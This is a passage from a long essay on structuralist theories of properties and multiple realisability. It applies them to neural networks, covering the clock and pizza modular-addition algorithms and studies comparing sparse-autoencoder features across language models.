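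The view also treats a world whose only law is F N G and a world whose only law is H N I as two possibilities, where strict structuralists see one. But even modest structuralists have to forbid some differences. Consider these two lawbooks:

World 1: P N Q, Q N R

World 2: P N S, S N R

The condition for being Q is "P N v, v N R", and the condition for being S is the same. A modest structuralist therefore has to say that Q and S are one property, and that the laws about Q and the laws about S are the same laws written with a different letter.

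Gibbs applies another series of worlds to modest structuralism. In the first, F necessitates ten properties and H necessitates one of them. In each later world H necessitates one more, until F and H both necessitate all ten. Keeping the names of the ten then no longer distinguishes F from H, because both have the same relations to the same properties. A modest structuralist has to say that F and H are one property, so the total falls from twelve to eleven.

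| | Strict structuralism | Counterpart version | Modest structuralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could A and B have mirrored roles in one world? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Could two properties have the same relations to the very same properties? | No | Yes | No |
| Are F N G and H N I different possibilities? | No | No | Yes |

Only the counterpart version allows two distinct properties at the end of both of Gibbs's series. Its defenders therefore don't have to explain why a property suddenly disappears, but they accept that a role may not pick out a single property.

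### Using shapes to fix powers

Yates takes no position on whether Lowe's regress is fatal, but proposes a way to avoid it. People who define basic physical properties by their causal relations usually assume that these relations hold only between basic physical properties. Yates rejects this assumption and adds complex properties, such as shapes and patterns, to the structure of relations.

The idea comes from functionalism about the mind, which defines pain partly by its relations to things that are not mental states, such as tissue damage and wincing. In Yates's "inverse functionalism", charge and other basic powers get their natures partly from their relations to things like the pattern a magnet produces in iron filings. This inverts ordinary functionalism because the realised properties help to define their realisers.

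Shapes are suitable because they have mathematical definitions. A thing is a sphere of radius R, centred at (x0, y0, z0), if every point on its surface satisfies:

(x − x0)² + (y − y0)² + (z − z0)² = R²

Spheres roll down slopes because of their shape, but the formula for a sphere includes nothing about rolling or anything else that spheres do. Someone can therefore know what it is to be spherical without knowing any causal laws, so this property is a good place to end a chain of definitions.

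A steel ball is spherical because of the properties and arrangement of its particles. This creates a difficulty, because the particles' powers help to explain the shape, which in turn helps to make those powers what they are. Yates accepts this two-way dependence and compares it with an example from the philosopher Naomi Thompson, in which an organism consists partly of its organs, but an organ may be a heart partly because of what it does in the organism. Yates adds that anyone who defines powers by their place in a structure made of those powers already needs this kind of dependence.

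If shapes exist only where something has them, the theory also rules out a universe that contains only one electron, because nothing there would have the complex shapes that charge needs. Yates describes a weaker version that requires only that the laws of physics allow such shapes.

Inverse functionalism answers Lowe's objection, but it doesn't settle Hawthorne's case. However many shapes we add to the lawbook, A and B could still have the same relations to all of them.

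### Laws that are not causal

Nora Berenstain argues in *What a Structuralist Theory of Properties Could Not Be* that causal profiles leave out some features that properties have according to physics. Quantum mechanics represents each measurable quantity by an operator, a mathematical rule that turns one state into another. The operators for an electron's spin along two perpendicular directions give different results depending on the order in which they are applied, so an electron with a definite spin in one direction has no definite spin in the other. A definite spin in one direction precludes a definite spin in the other, but does not cause its absence. This preclusion is part of the modal profile of the two quantities, and it is hard to see how a purely causal profile could include it.

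Berenstain also denies that a star causes the spacetime around it to curve, partly because one can derive the distribution of mass from the curvature and vice versa. This reason is weaker, since one can also work out a flagpole's height from its shadow, even though the flagpole causes the shadow.

Conserved quantities are a better example. Physicists connect the conservation of energy with a symmetry, namely that the laws are the same at all times. Berenstain, following the philosopher Marc Lange, explains that this symmetry could be a by-product of the forces that happen to exist, or a higher law that constrains every force. Energy would have the same causal powers either way. But if the symmetry is a higher law, energy would still have been conserved if the forces had been different, and physicists can expect any new force to conserve it. Bird would reject the distinction, because he thinks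 all laws follow from the natures of properties.

Berenstain recommends that structuralists replace the causal profile with a nomological profile, which includes every lawlike relation, causal or not. This would help tell apart properties that differ only in their non-causal relations, but not A and B, because their roles could mirror each other in the higher laws too.

### Replacing causation with a variable

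Even strict structuralists keep the symbol N, which stands for causal necessitation. If charge is nothing beyond its place in a pattern, it is natural to wonder whether the same is true of causation. Hawthorne uses the name "hyperstructuralism" for the view that it is. A hyperstructuralist replaces N with a variable too, so the toy lawbook with five properties becomes:

∃R ∃F1 ∃F2 ∃F3 ∃F4 ∃F5 (F1 R F2 ∧ F1 R F3 ∧ F2 R F4 ∧ F4 R F5 ∧ the closure clauses)

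Hawthorne assumes that nobody accepts this view. The mathematician Max Newman explained the problem with it in 1928, in response to Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world. Take any five properties, such as being red, square, loud, sour and heavy. Let R relate red to square and to loud, square to sour, and sour to heavy, and hold in no other case. The formula is then true, including its closure clauses. It would be just as true of any other five properties, so we learn from it only that there are at least five.

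Newman's point is general because a relation, in the mathematical sense, can be any list of pairs. If there are enough things, some relation arranges them in whatever pattern one likes. Russell conceded this in a letter to Newman. A similar problem arises when researchers match a neural network to an algorithm without restricting the mapping.

If a hyperstructuralist required R to be a natural relation rather than an arbitrary list of pairs, the account would depend on something other than pure structure, because "natural" would have a meaning that did not come from its place in the pattern.

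Causal structuralists avoid Newman's objection because they do not let N stand for just any relation. Hawthorne thinks they can defend this by distinguishing the form of the world, which includes causation, identity and perhaps the relation of part to whole, from the properties that the form connects. The distinction doesn't seem arbitrary, but it means that if some other relation held between properties in exactly the pattern in which causation actually holds, causal structuralists would have to count that as a different possibility from the actual one. They therefore think that there is more to causation than its place in a pattern, although they deny this about charge.

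## Whether differently built systems share a property or only a description

Accepting that a causal profile fixes a property does not settle whether two differently built systems have the same profile. People call both humans and octopuses hungry, and may describe two quite different neural networks as using the same algorithm. In 1992 Jaegwon Kim argued that one such term may cover several properties, as "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite.

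### Jade and induction

The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike but have different chemical compositions. Suppose a geologist measures a hundred pieces of jade and finds that all are about 3.3 times as dense as water. If all hundred were jadeite, the result is a poor guide to nephrite, whose density is closer to 3. A finding about some jade may therefore not hold for the rest. Kim concluded that jadeite and nephrite are proper scientific kinds but jade is not.

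Kim thought the same of mental states with several realisers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, he assumes that causal powers individuate scientific kinds, and that each instance of a mental state has exactly the powers of its realiser. If C-fibre firing in humans and cavity inflation in Martians have different powers, then human pain and Martian pain belong to different kinds. A doctor who finds a drug that quiets C-fibres, for example, has learned nothing about how to treat pain in Martians.

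Subset theorists deny that pain has all of its realiser's powers, so they can resist the conclusion that there are two kinds of pain. But if pain has only the few powers that its realisers share, there may be little to discover about pain in general. Lawrence Shapiro developed this worry into a dilemma in 2000. If two realisers share most of the properties that matter to a function, they are not really different ways of performing it. If they share few, few laws hold for both, and those laws are "numbingly dull", such as the law that mousetraps can catch mice. Colin Klein pointed out in 2008 that materials scientists have discovered a lot about brittle steel, but that hardly any of it applies to brittle glass.

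Having different realisers does not always prevent induction. Temperature has different realisers in a gas and in a vacuum, but heat flows from hotter things to colder ones in both. A physicist who had studied only gases could have correctly predicted the same for solids. Whether a kind is more like jade or more like temperature therefore depends on how much of what people learn from one realiser holds for the others, which they have to find out case by case.

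### Coarse minds and fine brains

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers make multiple realisation look common by describing minds coarsely and brains finely. Someone might say that a human and an octopus are in the same state, hunger, because both look for food, but that their brains differ because the cells are arranged differently. Their hunger would differ too if we described what each animal eats and what makes it stop, and their brains might be alike if we mentioned only nerve cells that respond to a shortage of food. Bechtel and Mundale thought mental and neural kinds match across species once we describe both in equal detail.

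They also pointed out that neuroscientists learn about human vision by studying macaques. This would be a strange method if the two species processed visual information in unrelated ways.

The objection works well against careless examples, but it assumes that we can compare how fine-grained two descriptions are. We can call a centimetre a finer unit than a metre because both measure length. It is much less clear what would make a description of hunger as fine-grained as a description of cells.

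Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, distinguishes two ways of dividing up the brain. Korbinian Brodmann's 1909 map used only anatomy, such as cell types and their distribution. Researchers who identify a visual area such as V1 also use its function, and the name "V1" stands for a pairing of functions with a place. If researchers use function to help decide what counts as the same area in macaques and humans, then finding that area in both is not independent evidence that the same kind of structure performs the function.

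### A stricter test and the evidence from neuroscience

According to *Multiple Realizability*, the philosopher Thomas Polger and Shapiro proposed a test in 2012 that excludes many supposed cases of multiple realisation. For a mental state, it has four conditions:

1. Psychologists class the two systems as the same.
2. Neuroscientists class them as different.
3. The features that lead neuroscientists to separate the systems are among those that lead psychologists to group them.
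4. The neural variation is greater than the individual differences that psychologists already recognise between the two.

The third condition excludes corkscrews that differ only in colour, because colour does not help to remove corks. The fourth excludes a well-known case in which experimenters redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of developing ferrets so that visual signals reached the auditory cortex. The ferrets could see, but did worse than ordinary ferrets on visual tests. Their sight differed as well as their brains, whereas multiple realisation requires systems to be "differently the same". Polger and Shapiro reject a case from human colour vision for a similar reason. People have slightly different light-sensitive proteins in their eyes, but these differences match differences in how they see colours.

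In 2012 Polger and Shapiro denied that camera eyes like ours and the compound eyes of insects pass the test for multiple realization. The two kinds of eye do the same thing in the same way when described coarsely, but they respond to different ranges of light when described in detail. In their 2016 book, Polger and Shapiro accepted the eyes as a genuine case under a revised test. So the result of even a careful test can depend on which features count as relevant.

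Ken Aizawa described a kind of case that is harder to dismiss, in which one difference compensates for another. If two wires are made of the same metal, and one has twice the length and twice the cross-sectional area of the other, they have exactly the same electrical resistance even though they differ in features that determine it. This answers the complaint that different realisers always produce slightly different functions. A sceptic could still say that both wires resist current in the same way, since one formula covers both.

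Figdor argues that neuroscientists already have a suitable concept of multiple realisation, which they call degeneracy. A cognitive function is degenerate if structurally different parts of the brain can each support it. The parts may belong to different people, or to one person at different times or at the same time. Brain scans often show activity in different areas when different people do the same task, and sometimes when one person repeats it. Figdor concludes that multiple realisation in living brains is a viable hypothesis, but not that it is widespread.

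Differences between the scans may not show multiple realisation. One person might memorise a shopping list by picturing it and another by reciting it, and then they would differ psychologically as well as in their brains. Figdor therefore separates cases of degeneracy that count as multiple realisation from those that do not. The scans are also crude, because each sample covers millions of neurons and samples are usually seconds apart, while much of cognition takes milliseconds. Still, the concept of degeneracy is good evidence against Bechtel and Mundale's claim that neuroscientists work on the assumption that multiple realisation is false.

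### Chemical kinds

Kistler argues in *Natural Kinds, Causal Profile and Multiple Constitution* (2018) that even chemical kinds depend on their causal profiles, although chemistry looks like the best place to find kinds that depend on what things are made of. Samples with the same microstructure are samples of the same substance, but different microstructures can also constitute a single kind. Kistler also denies that a single causal role is enough to determine a kind, since one kind can have many roles and different kinds can share a role.

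Haemoglobin carries oxygen in human blood, and haemocyanin, which contains copper instead of iron, carries it in the blood of octopuses. The two proteins share a role but differ in many other ways, including colour, so they are different kinds. However, many people have haemoglobin that differs from the usual form by one amino acid, with no effect on their health. It seems reasonable to say that their blood contains the same substance as everyone else's. The variant that causes sickle-cell disease also differs by one amino acid, but it distorts red blood cells, so there is more reason to treat it as a different substance.

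Even a harmless variant may differ from ordinary haemoglobin in some power, such as how fast it moves through a gel in an electric field. A strict causal structuralist, who counts every power, would have to say that being that variant is a different property. Anyone who wants one kind with several microstructures therefore has to leave some differences out of the profile. The argument still weakens the assumption that a difference in microstructure always makes a difference in kind. Kim's opponents can use this against the comparison with jade.

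### What artificial networks add

For decades, philosophers had to imagine examples of minds made of other materials. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, think that artificial neural networks are the most plausible man-made realisations of sophisticated cognitive functions so far. They base this on the networks' internal workings as well as their behaviour. Researchers can reconstruct a sentence's grammatical structure from a language model's internal states, and these states seem to affect the model's grammatical behaviour.

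McGrath and Russin's main conclusion is that multiple realisability would not entitle psychologists to ignore the brain, even though it would make mental kinds distinct from kinds of brain state. They use the example of chess, which people can play with wooden pieces, on a computer, or with coconuts in the sand, so no physical feature makes something a pawn. But someone who had to work out the rules by watching could learn a lot from noticing that the eight pieces in the front row have the same size and shape. Cognitive scientists are in that position because they do not already know the rules of the mind.

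If studying brains can be informative even when minds are multiply realisable, that undermines two opposed arguments. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks might merely implement the symbolic processes that psychologists already described, and would then have nothing to teach them. McGrath and Russin reply that studying a network that implements grammar could still show that the rules of grammar differ from what linguists expected. Bechtel and Mundale, by contrast, inferred from the usefulness of neuroscience that multiple realisation is false.

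Whether networks really share psychological properties with us is a further question. McGrath and Russin note that terms like "compositionality" and "executive function" do not specify exactly what a system must do, so a network could implement these capacities in unexpected ways. That looseness is useful for research, but it also makes it easier for a network to count as having the property. The grain objection applies to artificial networks here, as it did to octopuses. It helps to consider a task that people can specify completely.

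### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is addition that starts again after a fixed number, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59 and concluded that the networks did this in at least two ways. Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle, giving each number *a* the coordinates (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* is the angle between consecutive numbers. On a 12-hour clock, *w* would be 30 degrees.

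The clock algorithm adds the two angles, which it can do using the identity cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and a similar one for the sine. This requires the network to multiply features of the two inputs. Attention heads can do this because one input can determine how much weight another gets.

The pizza algorithm instead finds the midpoint between the two numbers. Midpoints of pairs with the same sum all lie on one line through the centre of the circle. For example, these pairs all add up to 5 on a 12-hour clock:

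| Pair | Direction of midpoint from centre | Distance of midpoint from centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 75° | 0.97 |
| 1 and 4 | 75° | 0.71 |
| 6 and 11 | 255° | 0.26 |

The directions 75° and 255° are opposite ends of one line. The network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it is in. This requires absolute values but no multiplication.

Each algorithm gives every possible answer c a score and chooses the highest. The scores are:

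Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the right answer, but the pizza's extra factor shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle, reaching zero when they are exactly opposite. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the sums are different. Networks can compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

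The pizza network had constant attention, which gives both inputs the same weight whatever they are. When the researchers isolated each of its circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the clock formula for about 75%. A network with ordinary, learned attention behaved more like a clock. Across networks trained with mixtures of the two kinds of attention, behaviour changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the share of learned attention grew. Networks near the boundary may use both algorithms at once.

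### One algorithm behind both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that clocks and pizzas are two realisations of one algorithm. They related it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets people find a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 meets both.

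This method does not apply directly to a prime number like 59 or 67, which has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues found that networks do something similar with approximate groups. In arithmetic modulo 67, a neuron might respond to 45, 56, 0, 11 and 22, which are neighbours on a circle that counts in elevens. It responds most strongly to the middle number, 0, and less to those further away. Other neurons use circles that count in different steps and so pick out different groups. The right answer is in every active neuron's group, and few wrong answers are in many of these groups.

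The researchers call this an abstract algorithm, a template that leaves some details open. They compare it with breadth-first search, which explores a network by visiting all the neighbours of a point before moving on to those neighbours' own neighbours. Programmers can store the list of points in different ways without changing the method.

McCracken and colleagues tested the idea on networks with one to four layers. In most cases they could replace first-layer neurons with simple waves without reducing the network's accuracy. They also predicted that the number of different circles a network needs would grow only logarithmically with the modulus. Clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention all fitted this pattern. However, the later layers of deeper networks with attention also contained more complicated waves, so the networks were not alike in every respect.

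Later that year, some of the same researchers examined groups of first-layer neurons together in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). In both networks, the neurons' inputs formed the same flat disc, the shape expected from the pizza algorithm. They concluded that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. A network that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, formed a doughnut shape.

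McCracken and colleagues challenge the original conclusion by describing clocks and pizzas as instances of a broader method, though they can accept that the two differ in detail. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also challenge it, but by disputing those details. If they are right, Zhong and colleagues misdescribed the difference between the two networks. A difference still needs explaining, because the score for the right answer depended much more on the distance between the inputs in one network than in the other.

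### Comparing algorithms without naming them

The researchers in these studies had to work out what each network was doing before they could compare the networks. Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a method that skips this step in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. An interpretation, in their sense, is a description of the algorithm a network uses. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if all their implementations are equivalent. Equivalent interpretations must therefore fit exactly the same networks.

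Nobody can list all the implementations of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva sample them. They change parts of a network that make no difference to how it does the task, which gives a variant with the same interpretation. Then they test whether the original network's activations are more like its variant's or a second network's. Two networks count as similar if a linear function can convert the activations of each into those of the other with little error.

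Let p be the proportion of trials in which the first network is closer to its own variant, and q the same proportion for the second network. The congruity score is 1 − |p + q − 1|. If the two networks use the same algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time, so p + q is about 1 and the score is about 1. If each is always closer to its own variant, p + q is 2 and the score is 0. A weakness of the formula is that p = 1 and q = 0 also gives a score of 1, although the networks are then easy to tell apart.

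Sun and Toneva first tried the method on a case where they knew the answer. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They devised six solutions by hand. Four begin by sorting the list. One of these then checks that the gaps between neighbours are all equal, and another checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. One replaces each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list and checks whether any two counts are the same.

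They converted each of the six solutions into a network and trained 100 variants of it, with two to six layers and widely varying widths. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same solution. It averaged 0.43 within the group of four sorting methods and 0.01 between that group and the other two solutions. Measuring congruity therefore distinguished the six solutions and also showed that the four sorting methods have something in common. No test of accuracy could have done this, since all the networks give nearly the same answers.

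Sun and Toneva then tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which a model should continue with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different methods to complete such sentences. The researchers made ten variants of each model by altering attention heads that the task did not require, and compared their activations on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. The models ranged from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, so size alone does not explain the agreement within families.

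This result is less decisive than the one for lists. Models in the same family also share their training data and much of their design, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. Two of the Pythia models scored higher than expected against GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only suggest a reason. The agreement with the earlier studies is reassuring because those studies examined the models' components directly.

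### Does the level of description make sameness arbitrary?

Sun and Toneva base their verdicts on a chosen level of description, and they prove that some such choice is unavoidable. Suppose we count two networks as sharing an algorithm whenever their descriptions match at even one level. We can describe every network as a single step that turns inputs into outputs, so all networks that give the same answers would have the same algorithm, and sorting a list would be no different from counting its members. At the other extreme, a description that includes every weight fits only one network. In practice, the experimenter sets the level by deciding which changes to a network leave its interpretation the same.

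*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains the point using David Marr's three levels: the goal of a computation, the algorithm, and the physical implementation. Each state of the algorithm corresponds to a group of many physical states, so different implementations can realise one algorithm simply because someone has grouped them together at that level. Multiple realisation in this sense is easy to achieve, and it does not imply the much stronger claim that any material whatsoever could realise the algorithm.

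This does not make every verdict arbitrary. Someone has to choose the distance before asking whether two cities are within 100 kilometres of each other, but the cities' locations determine the answer. Similarly, Sun and Toneva chose how to make their variants, but they could not choose to get a score of 0.01. People can also disagree about the facts at a given level, as the researchers who studied clocks and pizzas do.

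Some levels are also better than others, and Kim's question about induction helps compare them. If a grouping supports no predictions except those that follow from its definition, its members share little more than a description. The approximate remainder method supports more than that. Someone who had discovered in pizzas that the number of circles grows with the logarithm of the modulus could have predicted the same for clocks. But they would have been wrong to expect a clock's scores to fall as much as a pizza's when the two numbers are far apart. So clocks and pizzas share a property that helps predict how many circles a network needs, but for predicting which sums will be hardest for it, they share little more than a description, much like jadeite and nephrite.

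## Whether separately trained networks contain the same features

Researchers can write down every step of modular addition, but not every step a language model takes to continue an ordinary sentence. To compare language models, they therefore usually match sparse autoencoder latents rather than whole algorithms. They can match latents by the inputs that activate them, by their directions, or by their effects, and the amount of overlap they find depends a good deal on the method. It also depends on the autoencoders, because two autoencoders can produce different sets of features for the same network.

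### Latents that respond to the same text

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared two small language models with different designs. Pythia-160M is a transformer, a type of model that uses attention heads. Mamba-130M has no attention heads and instead reads text in order, updating a running summary at every token. Both models learned from the same texts and divide text into the same tokens.

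The researchers trained an autoencoder with 24,576 latents on each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24, then ran a million tokens through both models. For each Pythia latent, they found the Mamba latent, in any layer, whose activations correlated with it most strongly. A correlation of 1 means that two latents rise and fall in exact proportion. Across all Pythia latents, the best match had an average correlation of 0.681. That average would exceed 0.196 less than 1% of the time if random autoencoders replaced Mamba's.

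It is hard to judge a score of 0.681 without knowing how high such scores can get. Wang and colleagues therefore made two easier comparisons, in which less had changed:

| What differs from the original | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the autoencoders' training run | 0.806 |
| Also the training run of the Pythia model | 0.725 |
| Also the architecture (Mamba instead of Pythia) | 0.681 |

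Most of the shortfall from a perfect match is present even when the language model stays the same. Two sets of autoencoders for the same model fall 0.194 short on average. Retraining the model lowers the average by another 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by another 0.044. These figures only roughly separate the effects, partly because each score is the best of many candidates, and Mamba's 24 layers provide twice as many candidates as Pythia's 12.

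Simple latents matched best. A latent in each model responded to the phrase "more or less", and the two had a correlation of 0.83. Another pair responded to books, hymns, videos and similar works, but had a correlation of only 0.355. Two latents can respond to the same broad theme but most strongly to different examples of it. Latents with correlations below about 0.2 mostly had no recognisable subject. A middling correlation could therefore indicate either a shared feature with different top examples or two different features.

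### Latents with a similar arrangement

Two models might respond to the same things but arrange their features differently. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, matched latents across models by their activations, then compared how their directions were arranged in each model. For instance, if the latents for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model, their partners in the other might be too.

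The researchers used two measures. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distances between all the latents in one model and correlates them with the corresponding distances in the other. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds linear transformations that make the two sets of directions agree as well as possible. For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA gave a score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired the latents at random. RSA gave 0.195, compared with about 0.0004 for random pairs.

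Rotating a whole set of directions leaves every distance unchanged, so a rotation like the one between the two networks with perpendicular plurality directions would not lower the RSA score. SVCCA's transformations can also stretch a space in some directions and shrink it in others, so differences of that kind lower its score less. The gap between the SVCCA score of 0.70 and the RSA score of 0.195 therefore suggests that the two Gemma models' features line up well only after a lot of stretching.

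The scores also describe only a selected group of latents. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and the like. They kept only pairs that shared a keyword among their five strongest tokens, and removed pairs where several latents had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. A score of 0.70 therefore means that latents that already looked alike were also arranged similarly, which did not have to be the case. It does not mean that the two models share 70% of their features.

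Smaller groups of latents, each about a single subject, gave mixed results. In two Pythia models, 24 pairs of latents about emotions scored 0.83 on SVCCA, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. In two Gemma models, 21 pairs about countries scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 after shuffling, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

### One set of latents for four models

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single autoencoder on four language models at once, instead of matching latents afterwards. The models, one each from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, have between one and two billion parameters and split text into tokens differently. One may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The researchers therefore compared activations only at points where all four models had just read the same stretch of text.

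Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share one list of 32,768 latents. Each latent is supposed to stand for one feature, even though it can have a different direction in each model. In one version, for example, latent 8319 responded to the word "free" in all four models.

In about half of the training steps, the procedure scales each model's latent values to the same overall size, adds them across the four models, and keeps the 128 latents with the highest totals. In the other steps, one randomly chosen model determines the 128. The procedure then trains each decoder to reconstruct its own model's activations, both from that model's latent values and from those of the other three.

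After training, each model can select latents by itself. When the models did this, the shared autoencoder explained 80.3% of the variance in the activations on average, or 96.6% of the 83.1% that separate autoencoders explained. Of the 128 latents selected for a given token, about 59 were common to all four models, compared with about three expected by chance. The median correlation of a shared latent's values between models was 0.785, compared with 0.428 for separately trained autoencoders whose latents the researchers matched afterwards.

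#### How far joint training creates the agreement

Some of this agreement is expected because the training rewards it. In an earlier version of the experiment, Ognev and colleagues did not reward reconstructing one model from another's latents. The median correlation was 0.698 instead of 0.874, and all four models agreed on 10 of a latent's 50 strongest tokens instead of 20. Yet each model's reconstruction from its own latents was almost as good, at 94.3% of the separate autoencoders' level instead of 94.5%. Latents that agree less can therefore describe the models about equally well, and the training objective is responsible for a good part of the agreement. Even the 0.698 correlation reflects joint training, since the models still had to use the same latents at each step.

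On the other hand, matching separately trained autoencoders probably understates what the models have in common. Ognev and colleagues found a median correlation of only 0.77 even when they matched two autoencoders trained on the same Qwen model.

Better evidence comes from models that the researchers added later. They froze the latents shared by the original four models and trained only an encoder and a decoder for each new model. Another company released Hunyuan-1.8B after the researchers had trained the shared autoencoder. They reconstructed its activations slightly better with the frozen latents than with an autoencoder of its own (101%).

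The new encoder is trained to reproduce the selections that the original models make, so the test is not blind. But these encoders are very simple and can pass on only information that is present in Hunyuan's activations. Those activations must therefore contain much of the same information in an easily readable form. This is evidence that Hunyuan represents the information, but not that it uses it.

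The text may also explain some of the sharing. Any network that takes text as input receives the word "free" in some form, so a latent for that word is little evidence of what the network has learned. Ognev and colleagues repeated their measurements on Wikipedia, which they had not used to train the autoencoder, and still found a median correlation of 0.72. They conclude that the sharing is a property of the models and not of the training text. The test does show that the result extends beyond one collection of texts, but a detector of the word "free" would work on Wikipedia too. Including a network with random weights would be a stricter test, since Solinsky and Pakhomov found that autoencoders can reconstruct an untrained network about as well as a trained one.

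The decoders' directions provide evidence that does not depend on which latents each model selects. Ognev and colleagues compared these directions across models and obtained an SVCCA score of 0.34, against 0.17 for shuffled pairs. The similarity is clearly above chance but much weaker than the agreement in activations.

### Features that only one model seems to have

A crosscoder also learns one list of latents for several models, but researchers mostly use it to look for differences, usually between a model and a further-trained version of itself. A latent that helps to reconstruct one model's activations but contributes nothing to reconstructing the other's may represent a feature that the other model lacks. In 2026 Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken extended the method to models with different architectures. They reported a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in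 Qwen3-8B, one for American exceptionalism in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and one for refusing copyrighted material in GPT-OSS-20B.

These differences are plausible, since the companies used different texts and taught their models different rules. But it is harder to show that a model lacks a feature than that it has one. Wang and colleagues warn that a crosscoder could produce two separate features when two models respond to the same theme but more strongly to different examples of it, as with the pair of latents for books and hymns. They could not identify any feature that only Pythia or only Mamba had.

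Ognev and colleagues found that many apparent differences between models disappeared with further testing. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 latents seemed to belong to only one model. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, 305 of these still did, 497 were shared, and the rest were too rare to classify. The researchers then checked the 66 most promising candidates from the larger sample against the encoders' responses before the top 128 were selected. In 41 cases, another model had responded to the same passages. Only 24 latents, or 0.07% of the list, responded in one model alone, and 21 of those belonged to Gemma, whose activations are on a far larger scale than the other models'.

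Joint training favours latents that several models can use, so features found in only one model may never have got a latent. The 99.93% figure therefore does not show that all the models share that proportion of what they represent. A shared autoencoder may undercount the differences between models, while a crosscoder may overcount them.

### Retraining the autoencoder on the same network

If two autoencoders trained on the same network find different features, the difference cannot come from the network. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that the runs shared just 30% of their latents. They matched latents one to one and counted a pair as shared only if the match held for both the directions the encoder reads and the directions the decoder adds.

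Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the problem on a larger scale, with 96 autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2, an older language model. The autoencoders received the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. For each latent, the researchers counted how many other runs contained a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The overall figure is higher than Paulo and Belrose's, but it doesn't show that theirs was wrong, because these autoencoders had only 16,384 latents and the test ignored the encoder.

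Removing the stable latents damaged GPT-2's predictions more than removing the unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. They used this ratio because the unstable latents were active less often. Automatic explanations mentioned fragments of words for 39% of the unstable latents and 11% of the stable ones.

#### When a subspace recurs but its latents do not

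Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable latents are different ways of dividing up the same region of activation space. Suppose that three latents from one run point along the axes of a three-dimensional space:

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

A second run finds these three instead:

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

Each set consists of perpendicular unit vectors that span the space. But the highest cosine between a vector in the first set and one in the second is 2/3, or about 0.67, so none of the latents reappears by the 0.7 standard. The two runs share the space, or subspace, that their latents span.

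In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents accounted well for those of other runs. The researchers also built artificial data in which 80 features pointed in many different directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the proposed mechanism can produce instability, though not that it explains every unstable latent in GPT-2. The recurring subspace is also large. Its effective dimension, a measure of how many directions it uses, is about 60% of that of the whole activation space, so knowing the subspace does not narrow the possible directions very much.

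If later layers respond in the same way to all directions in a subspace, there may be no fact about which of those directions are the network's features. The unit that two networks could share would then be the subspace. But if a later layer responds to only one of the directions, that direction has a causal role that the others lack, and an autoencoder that doesn't find it has missed something about the network.

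#### More data and other designs

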